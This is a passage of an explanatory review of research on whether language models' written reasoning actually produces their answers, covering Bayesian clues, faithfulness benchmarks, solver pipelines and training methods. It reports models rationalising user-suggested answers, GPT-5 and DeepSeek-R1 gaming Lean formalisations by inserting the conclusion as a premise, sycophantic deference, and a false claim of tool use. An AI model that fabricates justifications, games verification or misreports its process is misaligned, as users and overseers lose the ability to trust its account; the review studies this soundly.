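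Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the logs helped for some reason other than their ordinary meaning. They suggest that consistency matters more, because accuracy dipped when only some of the training logs came from other mazes and recovered when all of them did. The logs may also help in the way dots do, by giving the model a lot of room to compute, since they often run to more than a thousand tokens. iGSM chains are much shorter, which might be why swapping them gave no benefit. This explanation is a guess, because neither study looked for such computation inside its models.

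### Should anyone read the text as reasoning?

Because of results like these, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop calling the text before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that the text improves answers and don't object to research on how it helps the model, but they object to users treating it as an explanation. Models imitate human writing, so some passages may look like reasoning by accident, and a model may write "aha" without having discovered anything.

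They suggest, as a speculative alternative, that the text works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, a model may learn to write some addition A that makes a right answer more likely:

P(right answer | T and A) > P(right answer | T)

This formula does not require A to make sense to people. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite one of their own studies, in which people who saw a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, became more likely to accept wrong answers. They recommend checking the answer itself where trust matters.

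The iGSM study by Puduppully and colleagues supports part of this position. The paper that introduced iGSM had taken its models' short solutions as evidence of planning, because the models seemed to select only the quantities they needed. But the training solutions were equally short, and every question asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When Puduppully and colleagues asked for an earlier quantity instead, the model sometimes kept calculating towards the last one. Among correctly answered problems, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant facts.

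The same study, which Kambhampati co-authored, also contains the best evidence against the stronger claim that the meaning of the steps doesn't matter. On problems with 20 operations, harder than any in training, the model trained on valid chains was right 83.3% of the time. The model trained on swapped chains was right 16.5% of the time, about the same as always answering 0. If any consistent text were enough, the swapped chains should have worked much better. Partly scrambled chains also worked less well the more they were scrambled.

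On unfamiliar mazes, by contrast, swapped logs often gave better results than correct ones. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because those mazes had new layouts on a grid of the same size, while harder iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence. That fits the previous section's argument about serial depth, and the content of the steps seems likely to matter more for such problems. But the model trained on valid chains also wrote many invalid ones, so even on those problems a reader can't assume that a particular chain is a correct derivation.

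All the models in the maze and iGSM experiments were small, and most learned only from artificial text. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they retrained Qwen3 8B, which had already learned ordinary language, but these experiments don't show that the percentages hold for today's leading systems.

### What an invalid step shows about cause

An invalid chain of reasoning can show that its content was not enough to produce the answer. For example, the lines about canned peas could not have supplied the 11. But the text may still have had an effect, since even a row of dots, which supplies no information, can help.

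For chain (d), at least four explanations are possible:

- The model had computed £8 before it wrote anything, and ignored the steps.
- It correctly used 12 but wrote 14, like the author who miscopied −41.
- It used the 14, subtracted wrongly and was lucky.
- It used the positions of the written tokens for a calculation of its own, as models do with dots.

The editing test described earlier would distinguish between some of these possibilities. An experimenter could change the 14 to 15 and stop the text at "20 − 15 =". An answer of £5 would mean that the model used the written number, £7 would suggest that it used the number but repeated its subtraction mistake, and £8 would suggest that it did not use the number. To find out whether the extra tokens help regardless of their content, the experimenter could compare the model's accuracy on many similar problems with a row of dots and with no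 text.

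## What a reader can infer from the text alone

Most people who read a model's reasoning have only the question, the steps and the answer. They cannot edit a step and rerun the model, or inspect its activations. They can still treat the text as evidence of how the model got the answer, much as a teacher checks a pupil's working for signs of copying.

Evidence supports a hypothesis if it turns up more often when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Here the hypothesis is that the written steps produced the answer, and the alternative is that something else settled it. (Sometimes each is enough on its own, but two possibilities will do to show how the argument works.) The rule for updating is:

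odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | steps produced the answer) / P(text | something else did)

Statisticians call the fraction the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 1, the text should not change the reader's mind at all.

### How much a valid chain counts

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model writes a valid chain of reasoning 90% of the time when its steps produce the answer, and 80% of the time when something else does. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, so a reader who started at even odds and then saw a valid chain should put the probability that the steps produced the answer at about 53%.

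The ratio is close to 1 because a model that already has the right answer can usually write good reasoning for it. Weaker models may find this harder. The small models that Richards and colleagues tested wrote valid explanations in only about half of the cases where they left out a planted guess. With 50% in place of 80%, an even chance would rise to 64%. For a very capable model, the two figures might be 99% and 98%, and an even chance would hardly change. Validity therefore becomes weaker evidence that the written reasoning produced the answer as models get better at writing valid arguments.

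A long chain has the same problem. A model that can write one good line of a rationalisation can probably write the next, so the steps are not independent pieces of evidence. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the ratio of 1.125 to each of twenty valid steps and conclude that the probability is 91%.

A reader's initial estimate of whether the model relied on its written steps matters much more than whether those steps are valid. With a likelihood ratio of 1.125, seeing valid steps raises an estimate of 10% to only 11%, and one of 90% to 91%. Bao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo relied almost completely on its steps for school maths problems and largely ignored them for six-digit addition. Knowing this would tell a reader far more than checking whether a particular chain of reasoning is valid.

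### A mistake that carries through to the answer

Suppose the model writes "4 × £3 = £13; £20 − £13 = £7" and answers £7. If it used the written £13, that slip explains the wrong answer. If it got its answer some other way, it would probably have reached the correct £8 or made an unrelated error. It would be quite a coincidence if it reached £7 separately and also wrote a slip that leads to £7.

Say that such a slip appears 5% of the time when the steps produced the answer and 0.2% of the time when they did not. The ratio is 25, and even odds rise to 96%. The table puts this next to the other things a reader might find, again with invented figures:

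| What the reader finds | If the steps produced the answer | If something else did | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid chain | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| A slip that leads to exactly the wrong answer stated | 5% | 0.2% | 96% |
| Any other fault | 5% | 19.8% | 20% |

An examiner would prefer the first chain, but the second is much better evidence that the model used its steps. The argument resembles experiments in which researchers insert a mistake and see whether the answer follows it. Those researchers know that the mistake didn't come from the answer because they chose it themselves, but when a model makes its own mistake, the mistake and the answer may have a common cause.

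The figure of 0.2% is plausible only when there are many possible wrong answers and none is especially tempting. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a faulty argument can easily reach it by chance. A wrong answer can also be tempting because it is well known. If a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5p, but many people say 10p. A model could remember the 10p and write "£1.10 − £1 = 10p" to support it.

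### When the prompt suggests the wrong answer

The inference fails if the user has already said, "I think the change is £7." A model that takes £7 from the user needs a faulty step to reach it in writing, so an error that leads to £7 is no longer a coincidence. Such an error might appear in 40% of these cases. Compared with the earlier 5%, that gives a likelihood ratio of 1/8, which lowers the probability that the written reasoning produced the answer from 50% to 11%. Even the 5% is now too high, because a model that ignored the user would reach £7 only by accident.

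In Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, Claude's false value for the cosine fitted the final answer perfectly because Claude had worked backwards from the answer the user suggested. A reader should therefore check the whole prompt for the wrong answer, including earlier messages and pasted documents, before treating a mistake in the steps as evidence that they produced that answer.

### Other clues

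Several other observations should shift a reader's opinion, though all of them have innocent explanations too:

| Observation | What it suggests | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The steps do not support the stated answer | The answer came from elsewhere | The model used the right number and miscopied it |
| The facts change when someone asks a related question | The model chose the facts to fit the answer | The wording affected which fact the model recalled |
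| The task is too hard for the model to do without writing | The model used the text somehow | Many of the steps may still be superfluous |
| The question is easy or well known | The model may have had the answer already | It may have used the steps anyway |

The second observation requires a separate conversation but no technical access. The third relies on the limit on how many calculations a model can do in sequence without writing any text.

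### Whether right answers come with faithful reasoning

If faithful chains were much more likely to end in right answers, a reader could use the answer itself as a clue. The researchers behind *FaithCoT-Bench* collected chains from four models on logic, mathematics, biology and general factual questions. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
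| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

About 76% of the faithful chains ended in a right answer, compared with 48% of the unfaithful ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Overall, 67% of the chains were faithful, compared with 77% of those with right answers.

However, the experts assigned these labels by reading the chains, without access to what happened inside the models. They labelled 58% of the unfaithful chains that way because of a break in the reasoning, such as a gap, a contradiction or an irrelevant step. Chains with such breaks are more likely to end in wrong answers, whatever caused those answers. The labelling method therefore accounts for some of the link between faithfulness and correctness.

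Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, used the models' own probabilities instead and found no consistent link. A language model first works out which earlier steps each step needs. Suppose a chain consists of "4 × £3 = £12", then "£3 is a fair price for a pen", then the answer £8. The answer needs the first line but not the second. If hiding the second line changes the model's prediction of the answer, the model depends on something that the argument doesn't use. The score is the share of such dependence:

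unfaithfulness = dependence beyond the needed steps / total dependence on earlier steps

They then compared the scores of right and wrong answers with a statistic called Cliff's delta. For a random wrong answer and a random right one, it is the chance that the wrong one has the higher score minus the chance that the right one does. Zero means no link. For their largest model, Qwen3-30B, the results were:

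| | MATH | Omni-MATH-2 | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness of the whole chain | 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.18 |
| Unfaithfulness of the final answer | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.25 |

The first two columns are sets of mathematics problems, and the third contains questions that require several facts. When the answer was wrong, the chains were slightly more unfaithful on the mathematics problems but slightly less unfaithful on the factual questions. The pattern was reversed for the final answer alone. The other models also showed no consistent link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness.

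Unfaithfulness scores at the final answer tended to be higher when the model's uncertainty about the words in that answer was higher, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and question sets. A reader can't see this uncertainty in the text, because a firmly worded answer can still have a low probability under the model.

The measure responds to some hidden influences. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B an answer and told it not to mention having received it, the final answer's score on MATH rose from 3.1% to 5.0%. But the score covers only dependence on earlier steps. A model that ignored its steps and answered from the question alone would have almost no such dependence to divide up, so the score could miss the clearest kind of rationalisation. The finding suggests that a right answer is poor evidence of faithful reasoning, but it doesn't establish this for every kind of unfaithfulness.

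### Two checks that look alike

A reader might also hope to pick out the steps that mattered most. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text contains enough information for this. They stopped a chain just before a step, sampled 50 rollouts from that point and counted how many reached the chain's original answer. They did the same just after the step. The step's importance is the difference:

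importance = P(same answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

One chain of reasoning for a competition geometry problem contained two similar checks, both beginning "Alternatively, maybe". The first was about a possible error in setting up the problem, and it had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second, 85 steps later, was about whether point A had the wrong coordinates. The model had got a sign wrong, and finding this error raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. An attentive reader might have guessed that the second check mattered more because it was more specific, but could not have known from the text that the chance was still only about 52% at that point.

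Du and colleagues called a step *consequential* if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points, up or down. Fifty rollouts are too few to establish this from a single comparison, so Du and colleagues pooled the results from neighbouring steps and looked for places where the chance moved to a new level and stayed there.

They studied small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. In the main test, only about 2% of steps were consequential. They gave language models the question, the correct answer, the whole response and one step, and asked them to estimate the step's importance. Larger judges did better, but even the best scored six to nine times below the ceiling. (The ceiling allows for noise in the rollouts, which would stop even a perfect judge from getting full marks.)

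Training the judges on measured importance helped, mostly for responses with wrong answers. These are the results for the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest, on new problems from the same collections:

| | Responses with wrong answers | Responses with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked steps that were consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Estimated ceiling | 61–62% | 72% |

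The good result for wrong answers may be less impressive than it looks, because the step that was most often consequential in those responses was the statement of the final answer, which is easy to spot. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often invented its wrong answer at the end. A reader therefore can't assume that earlier mistakes led to a wrong answer, and should check whether a mistake leads to exactly that answer.

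In the same model's correct answers, steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work mattered more often than other kinds of steps. As with the word "wait", this is true only on average, so a reader can't use it to tell which checks mattered.

### What a high chance of success does not show

A step can be necessary even if its measured importance is zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that is good at evaluating logical expressions and gets the right answer from any point in its chain. A step that evaluates part of the expression has an importance of zero because the model would have done so in nearly every rollout anyway. But if the model had written something different there, it might have gone wrong.

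They seem to forget this when they compare models. They measured the share of responses in which the chance of a right answer stayed above 50% from the first step to the last. This share rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest, and from 24% to 61% when the smallest model used its thinking mode. They conclude that more of the problems were effectively solved before the response began.

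Even if nearly every rollout reaches the same answer, the model may not have had that answer already, because each rollout includes the rest of the reasoning. Before a competent pupil starts writing, we can be almost certain they will solve the pens problem with pencil and paper, but they may still need to write down the £12 to do it. To learn whether a model already has an answer, an experimenter has to make it answer immediately, as Boppana and colleagues did.

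The method is more informative about suggested answers. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with thinking mode on, 100 anecdotes whose writers asked whether they had been in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. This is a second reason to distrust a mistake that fits a suggestion, because the reader has less reason to think at the outset that the steps decided the answer.

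Almost all responses to AIME competition problems had a consequential step, while responses to easier school problems had one less often. This fits the clue that written steps matter more on hard tasks, though steps on an easy problem can score low simply because the model reliably writes the right ones.

### Whether people can tell which sentences mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people, nearly all with degrees, the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on school arithmetic. For each of 50 questions, participants had to say which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would change a later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised accuracy only to 40%. Experience with AI made no difference.

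One question shows why this was so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the total distance. The sentence to explain is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the earlier sentence that gives the sprint length. Without that remark, the model instead wrote about what it should find first. Deleting the sentence with the sprint length changed nothing important, presumably because the question still contained the figure.

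The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting how a deletion will change a model's next sentence. It didn't measure whether the deletion changed the final answer, and in this example it probably wouldn't have. People might do better if researchers asked them which calculation the answer depended on.

### Automatic judges of faithfulness

*FaithCoT-Bench* also tested eleven automatic methods for detecting unfaithful chains. It measured them by F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the unfaithful chains and raises few false alarms. Language models acting as judges generally did best. A judge that assessed whole chains scored between 65 and 79 on chains from two small models, and between 42 and 71 on chains from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

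The lower scores may mean that stronger models write more deceptive explanations, as the researchers believe. But random guessing also scored lower on the stronger models' chains. Unfaithful chains were generally rarer among them, which lowers F1 even if each one is no harder to detect.

The more serious problem is that the benchmark's correct labels came from experts who had read the same text as the judge. On GPT-4o-mini's logic answers, the judge scored 71, while inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changed scored 37. If the experts found a chain convincing and the inserted mistake showed that the answer didn't depend on it, the benchmark would count the experiment as wrong. The judge's high score shows that it agrees with human readers, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection was that readers can't see faithfulness.

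In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, so they didn't have to rely on readers to judge faithfulness. The best of the tests they compared intervenes on the text by replacing the reasoning with filler tokens, but the tests' performance varied with the task and the model.

Judges also disagree about simpler questions, such as whether a model has acknowledged a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with the keyword search and panel, and found that the choice of method changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve with the keyword search and panel but seventh with Claude. For hints from a professor, agreement between the two methods was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.06). Young concludes that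 researchers should report a range from several methods instead of a single figure.

A reader who uses a judge only to look for mistakes also needs to be careful. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) planted one illogical step in each of 450 mathematical solutions that people had marked as correct at every step. (They call this a test of "causal" faithfulness, but it tests whether steps follow logically, not what produced the answer.) Given a whole solution, three judges reported an error in 88–94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40–55% of the originals. A reported error was only about twice as likely in an altered solution as in an original. The judges identified the exact altered step in 56–68% of cases. They were also poor at noticing gaps. After the researchers removed 70% of the middle steps, the judges still rated the solutions at about 3 out of 4 for completeness.

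The three judges were GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, so current models would probably do better. Still, a reader can't infer what caused an error unless the error is real, so they should check the apparently faulty line themselves before drawing any conclusion from it.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

A language model's explanations carry some information about how it behaves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model was shown another's answer to a question and tried to predict how it would answer a related one. Also seeing the explanation for the original answer improved the predictions for every model evaluated.

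A reader can use the same idea without special tools, but has to choose the follow-up question well. If a model correctly explains the change for four pens, the reader can predict that it will give £5 for five pens. But any other correct method would also give £5, so a successful prediction hardly supports the explanation. A false premise allows a better test. Suppose a model wrongly dates a 1992 film to 1994 and concludes that it came out after a film from 1993. The reader can start a new conversation and ask whether it came out after a different film from 1993. If the model has learned the false date, it should get this wrong too. If it made up the date to support a "yes", it may well give a different date this time.

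## Making the answer depend on the written steps

A model that writes out its steps could still have answered straight from the question, so readers have to look for clues about whether it used the steps. Developers can prevent the model from answering directly, train it to rely more on its steps, or train it to report more accurately what it relied on.

### Running the steps as a program

The surest way to block the direct route is to have something other than the language model compute the answer. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model write its steps partly as a program, which a separate solver then ran. For the question "Would a pear sink in water?", their system works like this:

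1. The model splits the question into two: what is the density of a pear, and what is the density of water?
2. It answers both in ordinary language, for instance that water has a density of 1 gram per cubic centimetre.
3. It rewrites the answers in Datalog, a programming language for facts and rules, and adds a condition for sinking. One of the lines is Has_density("water", 1).
4. A Datalog interpreter runs the program and finds that the pear would not sink.

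The interpreter receives only the program, so the question can affect the answer only through what the model wrote. In Pearl's terms, the question has no direct effect on the answer. If someone changed the pear's density in the program to 1.2, the output would be that the pear sinks.

But this design doesn't show why the model wrote that program. The question gives no densities, so the model has to supply them. If it already expected the pear to float, it could pick a density to fit, much as Claude picked 0.8 for the cosine. Lyu and colleagues say they do not claim to make this first stage interpretable. In the extreme case, a model could answer the pens problem with the one-line program "change = 8", which would produce the answer but contain no reasoning.

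The interpreter also ignores the plain-language comments that the model writes alongside the code, and nothing in the main experiments forced the comments to match the code. A reader who checks only the comments may therefore be checking different steps from the ones the interpreter ran.

With OpenAI's Codex, the method was more accurate than ordinary written reasoning on nine of ten sets of questions. The average relative gain in accuracy ranged from 3.4% on planning to 21.4% on working out family relationships.

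*Logic-LM* (2023) applies the same idea to logic puzzles and describes the reasoning as faithful as long as the model formulates the problem correctly. A correct formulation makes the chain valid for the problem, but the chain can be faithful without one, in the sense used here. If the model misreads the price of the pens as £2 and a solver computes £12 change, the program still shows where the £12 came from.

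Later systems use more kinds of solver. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) includes examples for four kinds. But formal notation alone doesn't make the answer depend on the written steps. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (2025), the model translates the question into symbols and then solves it itself, so it can still produce an answer without using them.

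### Where the premises come from

A program that runs may still misstate the problem. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) follows the usual practice of reporting both the share of programs that run and the share of those that give the right answer. Even a right answer doesn't show that the premises were right. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) found this in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, where GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote Lean proofs for 303 logic problems.

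When a model wrote the premises and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported that they could not find a proof, even when the instructions pushed them towards a particular answer. Kim and colleagues then split the task into two stages. The model first translated the problem into Lean, and then had to prove the result without changing the translation. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added a premise at the second stage anyway. A language model classified 105 of these additions and judged that in 59 of them GPT-5 had added the conclusion as a premise.

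In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule that links winning in a place to winning at an event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion itself as a premise. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that translating the premise as "the United States won the most medals at the last Olympics" would make the proof trivial, and then used that translation.

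Lean accepted both proofs, but GPT-5 still answered "uncertain", apparently because it had identified its added premise as illegitimate. In this system the model generates the final answer itself, so the answer doesn't have to follow from the proof. To guarantee that it does, a developer has to take the answer directly from the solver.

A simple comparison of the two stages reveals GPT-5's additions, which a system could reject automatically. The comparison would not reveal DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because DeepSeek-R1 made it at the first stage. Splitting the task also lowered accuracy on the larger set of problems, from 85% to 70% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 76% for DeepSeek-R1, counting only outputs that Lean could run.

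*FOL-Proof* (2026) tries to catch mistranslations before the solver runs. A fixed procedure derives formulas from a linguistic analysis of each sentence, and a solver checks whether the model's translation is logically equivalent to them. This might catch a premise about Tokyo that was mistranslated as one about the Olympics, but it wouldn't supply the missing rule.

Missing premises are a particular problem in law, where documents often leave them unstated. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models judging legal claims were more accurate than solvers because they relied on assumptions that weren't in the text. The solver often returned "neutral" where a model had judged that the claim followed. Tying the answer more strictly to the written steps does reduce accuracy here, although a lawyer can at least see from the solver's "neutral" that the argument needs another premise.

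### Answering from the steps alone

Many questions don't translate well into a program. A developer can instead keep the steps in ordinary language and hide the question from the model that gives the answer. One call to the model writes the steps, and a second call receives only those steps:

P(answer | question, steps) becomes P(answer | steps)

This makes the whole system stepwise, in the sense introduced at the start. Suppose the first call outputs "four pens at £3 cost £12; she paid £20; find the change". The second call can calculate the £8 change only from this text and what the model learned in training.

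The text may already contain the answer, though. If the first call ends with "so the change is £8", the second can copy it and ignore everything else. Deleting that sentence helps, but the first call could still have reached £8 before writing the steps. The second call also doesn't have to use every line. If someone changed the £12 to £13, the second call could still multiply four by £3 and answer £8. The design guarantees that the answer depends on the text as a whole, but not that it depends on each step.

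Another version splits the question into parts and answers each in a separate call. If the original prompt contains a professor's opinion, those calls receive it only if the model repeats it in one of the parts. But the model had the opinion when it chose the parts, and could have chosen ones that favour the professor's view. For example, the parts could cover a job applicant's gaps in employment but not their qualifications. Each answer might be true and independent, but the selection of questions would still have determined the result.

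Lyu and colleagues discuss a similar method, least-to-most prompting, and say that splitting up a question does not guarantee faithfulness if all the reasoning is in ordinary language. Separate calls restrict what information can reach each answer, but they don't show how the model uses that information.

### Training a model to report its influences

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) still let the model reach an answer without relying on its written steps, but train it to report when it does. They add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and record the model's reasoning and answer. They also record its answer without the hint. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the version with the hint and predicts what the first model answered without it.

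If the simulator predicts correctly, the reasoning counts as faithful. If not, the original model has up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that it states the hint's influence and the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful rewrite more likely and the original reasoning less likely.

In one example, training made the deference of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to a user visible to readers but did not reduce it. The question was whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that a husband was saving for breakfast, and the user suggested that it was not. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning, but then called the act minor and answered "no" without saying that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes", then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective"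 and answered "no".

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator at first detected only 12% of the cases where a hint had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. The false alarm rate matters because a model that attributed every answer to the hint would also give a high detection rate. Accuracy on the questions usually fell by one or two points.

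The method has clear limits:

- **Hints against an answer:** for a note that marks an option as incorrect, a combined score for detection and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57%. For hints in favour of an answer, it rose from 34% to 72%.
- **Ordinary follow-up questions:** when the simulator had to predict answers to related questions instead, training improved its accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, this was because the answers became easier to predict, not because the reasoning became more informative.
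- **Transfer:** training on hints did not help with the related questions, or the reverse.

Hase and Potts reward reasoning for helping to predict an answer, but reasoning can do that without having produced the answer. For example, the sentence about aligning with the user's perspective seems to be a true report, but the user's opinion might have determined the "no" before the model wrote that sentence.

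### Rewarding dependence on the steps

Basu and Chakraborty, whose deletion tests were described earlier, propose directly training a model to depend on its written steps. Their method deletes a random step during reinforcement learning and rewards the model if its answer changes.

This could encourage bad habits. If the line "4 × £3 = £12" is removed, a competent model can recalculate it and still answer £8. The method would penalise that model and reward one that became confused and answered £20. It would also discourage a model from checking its work with a second calculation, since the answer would then depend less on each calculation.

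They tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 200 school maths problems. The average reward was −0.141, or −0.129 with an added safeguard, compared with −0.343 for training on correct answers alone. They describe the average reward as a measure of task performance, but also take it as evidence that training can make answers depend more on the written steps. It can't establish that, because they didn't repeat their deletion test after training.

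Another of Basu and Chakraborty's figures suggests that the answer hardly depended on the written steps. Their safeguard uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* to measure how much the probabilities of the possible answers change when a step is deleted. A value of zero means no change. During training it stayed at about 0.0000035, so deleting a step hardly affected the answer. They had set the minimum acceptable value at −0.05, but the divergence can't be negative, so the safeguard could not have had any effect.

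They also tried changing the instructions. When they asked a DeepSeek model to go through the indicators of a film review's sentiment one by one, the share of steps whose deletion changed the answer rose from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. Asking the model to explain why each step was necessary made almost no difference.

### Training for consistency

A model's answers to related questions can also provide a training signal. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose to score groups of answers together, with 0 for a consistent group and −1 for an inconsistent one, and to add this to the usual training objective:

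total = usual objective + λ × average consistency score

The number λ sets the weight given to consistency. To reduce flattery, for example, a developer could ask the model the same question with different user opinions and penalise it if its answers differ. This would remove the opinion's influence, whereas Hase and Potts train the model to admit it. Pres and colleagues also suggest training a model so that its descriptions of itself match its behaviour, and they include faithful written reasoning as an example.

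Consistency alone isn't enough, since a model that always answers £7 is consistent, so the formula still includes the usual objective. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made flattery worse. Even a model that answers £8 whatever the user suggests may have computed the £8 before writing any steps.

### What ordinary training does to the link

Basu and Chakraborty cite a finding that rewarding only correct answers lowers faithfulness by 10–14 points. It comes from Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, who compared publicly released versions of two small models:

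| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Worked examples | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

The 10–14 points are the differences between the second and last rows. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed MiMo's score, so the result is narrower than the citation suggests.

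The definition of the score also matters. Han and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a different answer and let the model continue. They counted a case as faithful only if it met two conditions. First, both with and without the flawed argument, the reasoning had to agree with the answer, or the text had to explain any change of position. Second, the flawed argument had to change the model's later reasoning or its answer. A model that silently corrected the flaw would fail, and so would one that openly corrected it and returned to its original position, because its final position and answer would be unchanged.

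Across the twelve models in the main study, most failures were inconsistencies after the flawed argument, and fewer were cases where the argument had no effect. The lower scores may therefore be partly because reinforcement learning made models more likely to recover from a planted error without explaining how. Such unexplained recoveries make the text a less reliable record, but they don't show that the models relied less on steps they wrote themselves.

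This may be why Basu and Chakraborty reached the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learning makes models use their steps. Their evidence also has problems, because the o4-mini results on film reviews looked faulty and the two DeepSeek models were distilled, meaning they learned by imitating text from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

Developers could reward valid steps as well as right answers, for example with process reward models. But a reward based only on the text scores sound working the same whether it produced the answer or was written to justify it, so it could teach a model to write better rationalisations. Han and colleagues found that an existing reward for step-by-step presentation was slightly higher on average for inconsistent outputs (0.67) than for consistent ones (0.63), though that reward doesn't measure validity.

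Rewarding valid steps might make them reliable enough for a model to depend on. In the experiments on sums modulo 97, small models learned to use a written step when it was reliable and to skip it when it often contained errors. To test whether rewarding validity has this effect, researchers would have to compare how editing the steps changes the answer before and after such training, because validity scores could rise whether or not the model came to depend on the steps.

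### Records of what a model did

Many systems now let a model search the web, run code or operate other software, and can log each action. Unlike written reasoning, this log doesn't rely on the model's account. Claude once said that it had used a calculator when it didn't have one, and a log of its tool calls would have shown that this was false.

But a log doesn't show why a model took an action. Suppose a model searches for the price of a pen, opens a page that says £3 and then answers £8. The log would be the same whether the model searched to learn the price or to find a source supporting an answer it already had.

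In the runs where GPT-5 added premises to its proofs, it had made 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 in other runs on the same problems. This suggests that it added premises after attempts without them had failed, though it doesn't prove that in any particular case.

An experimenter can test whether an action mattered by changing its result. Suppose the search returned a price of £4 a pen instead of £3. Four pens would then cost £16, so a model that used the price should answer £4 instead of £8. If it still answered £8 without questioning the new price, its answer probably didn't come from the search.

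## What a valid argument is worth when its origin is unknown

A customer can check whether she got the right change without any of these experiments. She can multiply four by £3 and subtract the £12 from £20 to get £8. That answer is correct even if the model copied it from somewhere and wrote the working afterwards.

Anyone who can check that an argument is sound has a good reason to believe its conclusion, however the author came up with it and even if the author is a liar. So a reader who has checked that a model's written steps are sound can believe its answer because of them, even if the model reached that answer some other way.

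Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. A reader can confirm with one multiplication that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but would need longer to find the factors of 8,051. A faithful account of how a model found them would not make the reader more confident that they are right.

### Discovery and justification

Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, argued that the theory of knowledge should replace people's actual thinking with steps that would justify their conclusions, because actual thinking is vague and often skips steps that a complete argument would need. Following Rudolf Carnap, he called the result a *rational reconstruction*, and he held that nobody can fairly object to it because people don't think that way. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, credits him with the names philosophers still use for how a conclusion is reached and how it is justified, the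 *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*.

Reichenbach gives the example of a mathematician, who finds a theorem in one way and presents it to the public in another. Many textbook proofs show the difference. One well-known formula gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

A common proof that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 first checks the formula for n = 1, where the sum and the formula both give 1. It then shows that if the formula holds for some n, it also holds for the next number, because adding n + 1 to n(n + 1)/2 gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. This proves the formula for every n, but nobody could have discovered it this way, since the proof needs the formula from the start. The discoverer may have noticed a pattern in small cases, or paired the first number with the last.

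If a model already has its answer before it writes out its reasoning, that reasoning may be much like this proof. It can still justify the answer, and it misleads only readers who take it as a record of how the model found the answer. Mathematicians know not to read a published proof that way, but users of a language model are more likely to make the mistake because the steps appear before the answer and often include remarks such as "wait" and "let me check".

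### A checked proof with a disputed origin

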